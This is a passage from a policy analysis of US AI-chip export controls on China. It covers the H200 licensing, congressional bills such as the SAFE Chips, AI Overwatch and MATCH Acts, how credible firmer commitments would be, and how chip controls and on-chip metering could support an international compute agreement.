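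Nvidia also benefited from Huang's access to the administration. He said on a podcast that Lutnick had phoned soon after it took office to call him a "national treasure", and that officials had been available whenever he had a concern. He campaigned for months to sell in China, which fits Kilcrease's view that the motive was commercial. The size of the lost sales cannot explain the outcome, since Nvidia was breaking revenue records at the time. It probably mattered more that one company cared intensely about the rule and could reach the people who wrote it. Nvidia's influence had limits, since the administration refused Huang's request to sell the newer Blackwell chips as well.

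The November rule appeared four days after he resigned. The scandal did not produce the rule, which is 132 pages long and must have taken far more than four days to write, but it may have made it harder for Commerce to resist the agencies that wanted the rule. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced Commerce's handling of Megaspeed but had published no findings by early December.

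The tightening also did not change the H200 policy. BIS has not withdrawn the January rule, and Nvidia has not said whether its halt is permanent. With Huang back in charge, the company could probably resume shipments under licences it already holds, without a new US government decision.

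## What would make a promise not to loosen chip controls believable?

A believable American promise not to loosen chip controls would be most immediately useful to allied governments. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Dutch company ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. The Dutch government will find it hard to ask ASML to give up more of those sales while American chip designers may soon be selling to China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls Washington's recent policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and argues that this makes planning difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

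Before they invest, companies also need to know how long a control will last. A Malaysian data-centre operator, for example, must decide whether to replace its Chinese customers or wait for Washington to reverse the November 2026 rule.

Governments might one day need a believable promise not to loosen chip controls as part of an agreement to limit AI development. If the penalty for breaking the agreement is losing access to chips, each party must believe that the others would keep withholding chips from a violator.

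### Why an administration's word is weak

Most American agencies must publish a draft rule and consider public comments before the rule takes effect, and people it harms can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export controls from both the comment process and this kind of court challenge. The president only has to notify two congressional committees before changing the rules and explain the purpose of the change. The provision sets no minimum notice period and gives the committees no power to object.

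BIS has used this freedom both to loosen controls and to tighten them. In January 2026 it opened the way for H200 sales without first asking for comments. In November it restricted remote access to chips in a rule that took effect three days after its release, and the same document withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, as National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access* notes. Speed is useful when BIS tightens a control, because a long consultation would let Chinese buyers stock up. Congress could preserve that speed by requiring consultation only for changes that loosen a control, though this would slow a determined president by a few months at most.

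Officials can also loosen a control by approving more licences under the same rule. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the Senate in June 2026 that keeping the most advanced chips from China was still the administration's headline policy, but that its chip policy had become less clear.

### Why a single lapse matters

Suspending an oil sanction for a month lets the target sell a month's oil. Chips last for years, so a short suspension can undo much of a long control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese companies would buy 100,000 chips a year without a control, and that each chip is useful for five years. They would eventually have 500,000 in use. If a control holds for nine years out of ten, but the companies stock up with 300,000 chips in the year it lapses, they have 60 percent of that number for half of the decade. The models they train in that time remain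 useful even after the chips wear out.

The January rule could have allowed a lapse on this scale. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, writes that it could let nearly 900,000 H200-class chips into China, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. He also cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, who warn that buyers can redirect chips once they are inside China. BIS could quickly restore the old policy, but it could not recover chips already in China.

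A commitment device for chip controls has to prevent the first lapse. A promise to keep any relief short is worth much less for chips than for fuel.

### A ban written into law

A statute can forbid officials to grant licences. Six senators from both parties introduced the *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 4 December 2025. The bill would require the Commerce secretary to refuse every application to send advanced data-centre chips to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies headquartered in those countries, wherever they operate. It has no presidential waiver. Its main limit is a total processing performance of 4,800, less than a third of the H200's. On 8 December, President Trump announced the H200 sales that the bill would have prevented.

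The ban has no end date, but the technical limits are fixed for only 30 months. After that, Commerce could change them with a majority vote of the End-User Review Committee and a briefing to Congress 30 days beforehand. The committee needs a unanimous vote to take a company off the Entity List, so letting every Chinese company buy a better chip would take fewer votes than delisting one company. The committee's members come from departments that the president controls, so after 30 months the ban would again depend largely on the president. The office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2025), who wrote the bill, confirms that the executive could then update the limits "as it sees fit".

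Congress has written export controls into law before. In 1998, after reports that American companies may have helped China improve its rockets, it reclassified commercial satellites as munitions and moved control of their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department. Presidents could not undo this by themselves, and Congress did not relax the law for more than 14 years. None of the AI chip rules has lasted nearly that long without major changes.

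Even if a ban is written into law, the executive still has to enforce it, and can neglect a control that it cannot repeal. A president who disliked the SAFE Chips Act could give BIS fewer investigators or read the definition of a data-centre chip narrowly. Either step would probably let through far fewer chips than open licensing, because large Chinese companies could not place orders openly.

### A chance for Congress to block licences

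The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in individual licensing decisions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. According to Khawam, Commerce would have to notify two committees at least 30 days before approving a licence for H200-class chips. During that time Congress could pass a joint resolution to block the sale.

The president could veto the resolution, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. The 2019 attempt on Rusal failed well before an override vote.

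The House bill copies the system that Congress has used since 1976 to review arms sales. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales, none of which has blocked a sale. He argues that the system works mainly through informal consultation. The State Department usually shows committees a planned sale 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, and generally holds it back if a senior member objects. But the department can ignore the objection, as it did in February 2025 with $8 billion of arms for Israel. Khawam doubts that such cooperation would develop for chips, because the bill's purpose is to restrain an administration that disagrees with it.

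Advance notice would help somewhat even if Congress never blocked a licence. The public learned in November 2026 that BIS had approved almost 880,000 chips for China by May. With 30 days' notice, opponents could have campaigned against the largest orders before any chip left the country. Such notice would make loosening politically harder, but only if voters and lawmakers were paying attention at the time.

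Another House bill would require Congress to approve exports of advanced AI chips to China. Under the Overwatch procedure, a president who wants to allow sales against Congress's wishes needs 34 senators to sustain a veto. Under this bill, the president would need a majority in both chambers. AIP's *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (2025) lists five Democratic co-sponsors and no Republicans.

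The House version of the Overwatch Act would have banned exports of any chip more powerful than the H200, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with no waiver. It would also have banned less powerful chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 if they exceeded the lower limits that apply to the H200. Nvidia therefore could not have designed a new chip to fit just under the ban, as it had with the H800 and the H20 under earlier rules. The bill would also have voided existing licences for H200-class chips.

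### The defence bill of December 2026

Congress may soon pass three chip bills together as part of the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed, approved adding them. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century. It also includes a pay rise for service members, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), so a president who vetoed the bill would be rejecting that too.

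| Bill | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans the best chips; adds conditions for others | Approved for the final defence bill; not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location or inventory tracking for exported chips | Approved for the final defence bill; not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Tightens controls on chip-making tools, including allies' tools | Approved for the final defence bill; not yet law |
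| Remote Access Security Act | Lets Commerce license remote use of chips | Passed by the House; not among the three additions |
| SAFE Chips Act | Bans advanced chips; fixes limits for 30 months | No recorded action since referral to a Senate committee |
| No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act | Requires Congress to approve exports to China | No recorded action since introduction |
| GAIN AI Act | Gives American customers priority | Dropped from the 2025 defence bill |

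The GAIN AI Act shows that a bill can fail even after the Senate passes it. The Senate approved it in October 2025 as part of that year's defence bill. Among other things, it would have required chip makers to offer chips to American customers first, as Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips* explains. Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the defence bill. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, counts the January 2026 rule as a partial success because the rule included the bill's core principles, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). But BIS can remove those principles from its own rule at any time.

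The politics have changed since then. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the administration had helped draft parts of the three bills but had not endorsed them. The White House added provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centres to the Overwatch Act.

The duration of the Overwatch ban is less clear. Eastland reports that it would block Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months, the term in the Senate version that Banks announced in July. Lau and colleagues, writing three days before Eastland, describe the updated ban as permanent. Both could be right if the ban has no end date but officials are allowed to revise its limits after 18 months.

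If the ban starts this winter and its firm period is 18 months, that period will end in mid-2028, before the next president takes office. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the law would mostly hold him to something he already says he wants. At the worked example's rate of one bad year in five, there is also about a 70 percent chance that the period would pass without one. The conditions on less powerful chips could have more effect. The Senate version required Commerce to certify to Congress that such exports would not reduce American supply or help unauthorised users gain remote access.

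The Chip Security Act addresses quiet neglect of the controls. If chips report their location, officials will find it harder to claim that they don't know where a shipment went. The industry has called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to install software that can track its processors. The act would make the promise more believable if both Congress and the Commerce Department could see the tracking results.

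### Binding Washington through its allies

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. A member that wanted an exception needed the consent of all the others, so in principle any ally could block an American sale. CoCom closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaves licensing decisions to each member.

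The U.S. Congress's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), as senators introduced it in April, puts most of its pressure on U.S. allies. They would have 150 days to match American controls on chip-making tools, extendable once by 90 days. If an ally refused, Washington would apply its own controls to that country's exports. It could lift them once the ally complied, but if officials found that the ally had later weakened its rules, Commerce would have to restore the controls within 60 days of that finding. This makes the threat against allies more believable than the one in the 1982 pipeline dispute, which President Reagan could drop on his own authority. According to Eastland, the final text still provides for negotiations before Washington acts, but it lets toolmakers service restricted machines with American permission. The April text would have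 banned such servicing.

The MATCH Act would also require tight controls on American toolmakers, assuring ASML that its American competitors faced similar limits. It would not stop Washington from allowing sales of finished chips to China. The Dutch government could deter those sales by announcing that it will allow more tool sales if Washington loosens its chip rules. The threat would be credible because ASML would want the business. Washington would then have to weigh the loss of Dutch controls against whatever it hoped to gain from chip sales. The danger is that one American lapse would end the allied controls too, giving China both chips and the machines to make them.

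### Paying for firmness

Compensation would leave exporters with less to gain from lobbying against a control. The US government has compensated farmers, in 1980, and rural phone companies that replaced Huawei equipment. Nvidia needs no compensation while demand for its chips exceeds supply, but Congress could agree now to buy unsold chips for public research if demand slumps. Licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, so replacing them in full would cost about $10 billion a year, and the government would own the chips.

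Lawmakers might not want to compensate Nvidia, one of the world's richest companies, for sales it was never allowed to make. Nvidia would also have a strong incentive to overstate its losses. A fund for smaller suppliers would be cheaper and easier to defend. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an article by a former congressman who opposes the three bills, argues that foreign sales help sustain specialised suppliers. If so, Congress could support those suppliers directly.

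Stockpiles and new mines would protect the chip controls indirectly, by reducing the damage China can do by retaliating. But the new American magnet factory that the Defense Department is supporting will not open until 2028. If an 18-month ban on loosening the controls began this winter, it would bind Washington while the United States still depended heavily on Chinese magnets. Without enough stockpiled material, Congress would be promising to bear shortages it has not yet prepared for.

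Giving the government a share of chip sales has the opposite effect to compensation, because the government then earns money by loosening the control. In the worked example, if selling to the target brought the sender 2 a year in revenue, the highest market cost it would tolerate would fall from 15 to 13. The actual revenue is too small to decide the matter, and the larger harm is probably to what others believe about the policy. An ally that sees Washington collecting a percentage may conclude that the rest of the policy is also for sale. But the charge also makes the chips less attractive to China, which Khawam notes is reluctant to pay a tariff to its main rival.

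### Triggers and expiry dates

An escape clause for chips should not depend on prices or shortages, because China could cause a shortage to trigger it. Even a suspension that expired automatically after 90 days could let in about 80,000 chips, which is Nvidia's latest quarterly sales to China at an assumed price of $30,000 per chip.

A better trigger is the target's own production. Once Chinese companies can make a certain chip well and in large numbers, withholding it achieves little. Congressman John Moolenaar's proposed limit for the H20 would work this way. Firms and allies would know in advance why the limit might rise. China could raise the limit by making better chips, but it wants to do that anyway. The main weakness is that officials who want to loosen the control could exaggerate Chinese output.

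The April text of the MATCH Act has a similar test. It covers tools that China and other countries of concern cannot make well enough, or in large enough volumes to meet 75 percent of their own demand. But it appears to test production as of the day the bill becomes law, and it covers certain tools regardless of the result. The test would therefore help decide which tools to control, but the text does not clearly provide for lifting those controls as China catches up.

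Export controls on computers offer a precedent for updating limits openly. Under a defence law for 1998, the president had to report to Congress any new performance limits for exported computers. In 2016 BIS raised a limit after such a report. This procedure allowed the control to keep up with technology and gave Congress advance notice of each change.

### Should Congress bind the president at all?

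Opponents of binding point to the satellite law. Townhall argues that the law encouraged foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts, so that buyers could avoid American export rules. The author, who voted for it in 1998, expects chip customers to respond the same way. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

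The comparison is weaker for a ban limited to China and a few other countries. The satellite law put American exports under munitions rules even when the customer was an ally, so a European company had good reason to avoid American parts. A German data centre would have no such reason under the SAFE Chips Act. The House version of the Overwatch Act would have made it easier for approved American cloud companies to send chips to friendly countries. The satellite precedent applies better to the MATCH Act, which covers foreign tools with any American content. A Japanese toolmaker that wanted to keep its Chinese customers would have a strong incentive to remove that content.

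Huawei's growth is also weak evidence against binding, because China wants its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones. Wei Shaojun, a Chinese semiconductor official quoted by Khawam, said China would remain determined to innovate independently even if it imported Nvidia chips. This also weakens the argument, reported in Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026), that selling chips would keep Beijing dependent on American technology.

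Technical change is a stronger objection. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the computing power used to train leading AI models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would grow 32-fold while the limits in the SAFE Chips Act stayed fixed. The best chips would improve too, so limits that now cover advanced products would eventually cover fairly ordinary ones. The control would then cost exporters more and probably protect less. Chatham House adds that companies such as DeepSeek have built competitive models by using limited hardware more efficiently, which makes chips a less reliable point of control.

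Additional chips are still useful when methods become more efficient. A company that learns to do twice as much with each chip gets more from every chip it imports, and rivals with more chips can use the same methods. Limits that go out of date are a reason to review a ban regularly, and the bills partly allow for this. Khawam prefers a lasting procedure to a fixed ban, because the arms-sales system has survived 50 years of changing threats. Yet the procedure he favours has never stopped a sale against a president's wishes, so outsiders have little reason to expect it to stop a sale of chips.

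A binding promise would also limit what the president can offer in negotiations. Washington linked H20 sales to supplies of rare-earth magnets, and a president who could not offer chips would have to offer something else. Being able to offer them is valuable to a government that expects another shortage. But China has less reason to create a shortage if it knows that doing so won't get it the chips. Congress could also bind only the most important controls and leave the president free to bargain with tariffs and shipping fees. The loss of bargaining power seems modest, since Beijing has kept out many of the H200s it was allowed to buy.

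### Promising a rival both firmness and relief

Before a rival agrees to limit AI development, it must believe that the chip controls will stay in place if it cheats and ease if it complies. Making one of these promises believable can undermine the other, which is an especially severe form of Pauly's assurance dilemma. An unconditional ban makes it easier to believe that the controls will stay, but almost impossible to believe that they will ease. With executive discretion, the president can offer relief quickly, but the rival may expect to get it without complying.

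Congress could write both promises into one law. The law could release a set number of chips to a rival each time inspectors confirmed that it had kept to the limits, and forbid any release without that confirmation. The April text of the MATCH Act sets up something similar for allies, under which controls can end when an ally complies and must return if it backslides. Section 1245, the 2012 law on Iranian oil, also tied repeated exemptions to measured cuts in purchases of that oil.

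Delivering chips in small batches would limit the damage from cheating. Suppose a rival is due to receive 120,000 chips over a year and inspectors need three months to detect a violation. A cheater would keep all 120,000 if they arrived at once, but only about 30,000 if 10,000 arrived each month. Small batches also expose the rival to risk, because it may dismantle a project or open its data centres to inspectors before most of the chips arrive. The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 would give it good reason to ask for more chips at the start.

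Chips that need renewable permission to run would ease this problem for both sides. Ansari describes a design in which small security blocks on the chip track a usage allowance that falls with each authorised computation. When the allowance ran out, the chip would need a new licence. Washington could deliver many chips early without losing control of them for good. But the rival would depend on a foreign government to keep its data centres working, and it might refuse that arrangement unless a neutral body issued the licences.

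### What proposed compute agreements leave unpaid

Ansari surveys several proposals for international limits on computing power. Belfield's proposal includes an international AI agency and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would use chip registries, licences and built-in caps on computation. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty in which the parties verify each other's compliance. As Ansari summarises them, these proposals focus on institutions and enforcement and do not cover who would pay for lost chip sales.

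Those losses depend heavily on which model the agreement follows. Under the nuclear treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons keep access to civilian nuclear technology. If a chip agreement copied that bargain, chip makers could still sell to every country that complied, and would lose only the customers who stayed outside or cheated. A general pause could cost much more. Nvidia's licensed sales to China are about 2 percent of its revenue, so a pause that cut its worldwide sales by a tenth would cost it nearly five times as much as losing those sales. Investors and workers in several countries, including the one that proposed the pause, would then want it to end.

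The drawbacks Ansari gives for controls built into chips are mainly technical. The security blocks in one design would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Another design routes all data through a separate guard processor, and its effect on speed is still unknown. Ansari's technical drawbacks don't include the loss of customers who might prefer a chip without such controls. Sellers would be less likely to lose those customers if every major chip-producing country required the same hardware.

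These controls would take longer to build than the bans now before Congress are guaranteed to last. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, which counts the computations a chip performs, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. That adds up to between five and a half and eight years, while the firm part of the Overwatch ban would last 18 months and the fixed limits in the SAFE Chips Act would last 30 months. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may spread to more countries in the meantime, which would make any such requirement harder to enforce.

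An earlier agreement would have to rely on cruder evidence. Cloud companies already keep records of how much computing power each customer uses, and power meters can reveal large data centres. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to hide their work. Ansari argues that inspectors need to be able to detect tampering, even if they can't prevent it. Detection would give a government grounds to stop the next delivery of chips, but its own exporters would still bear the cost.
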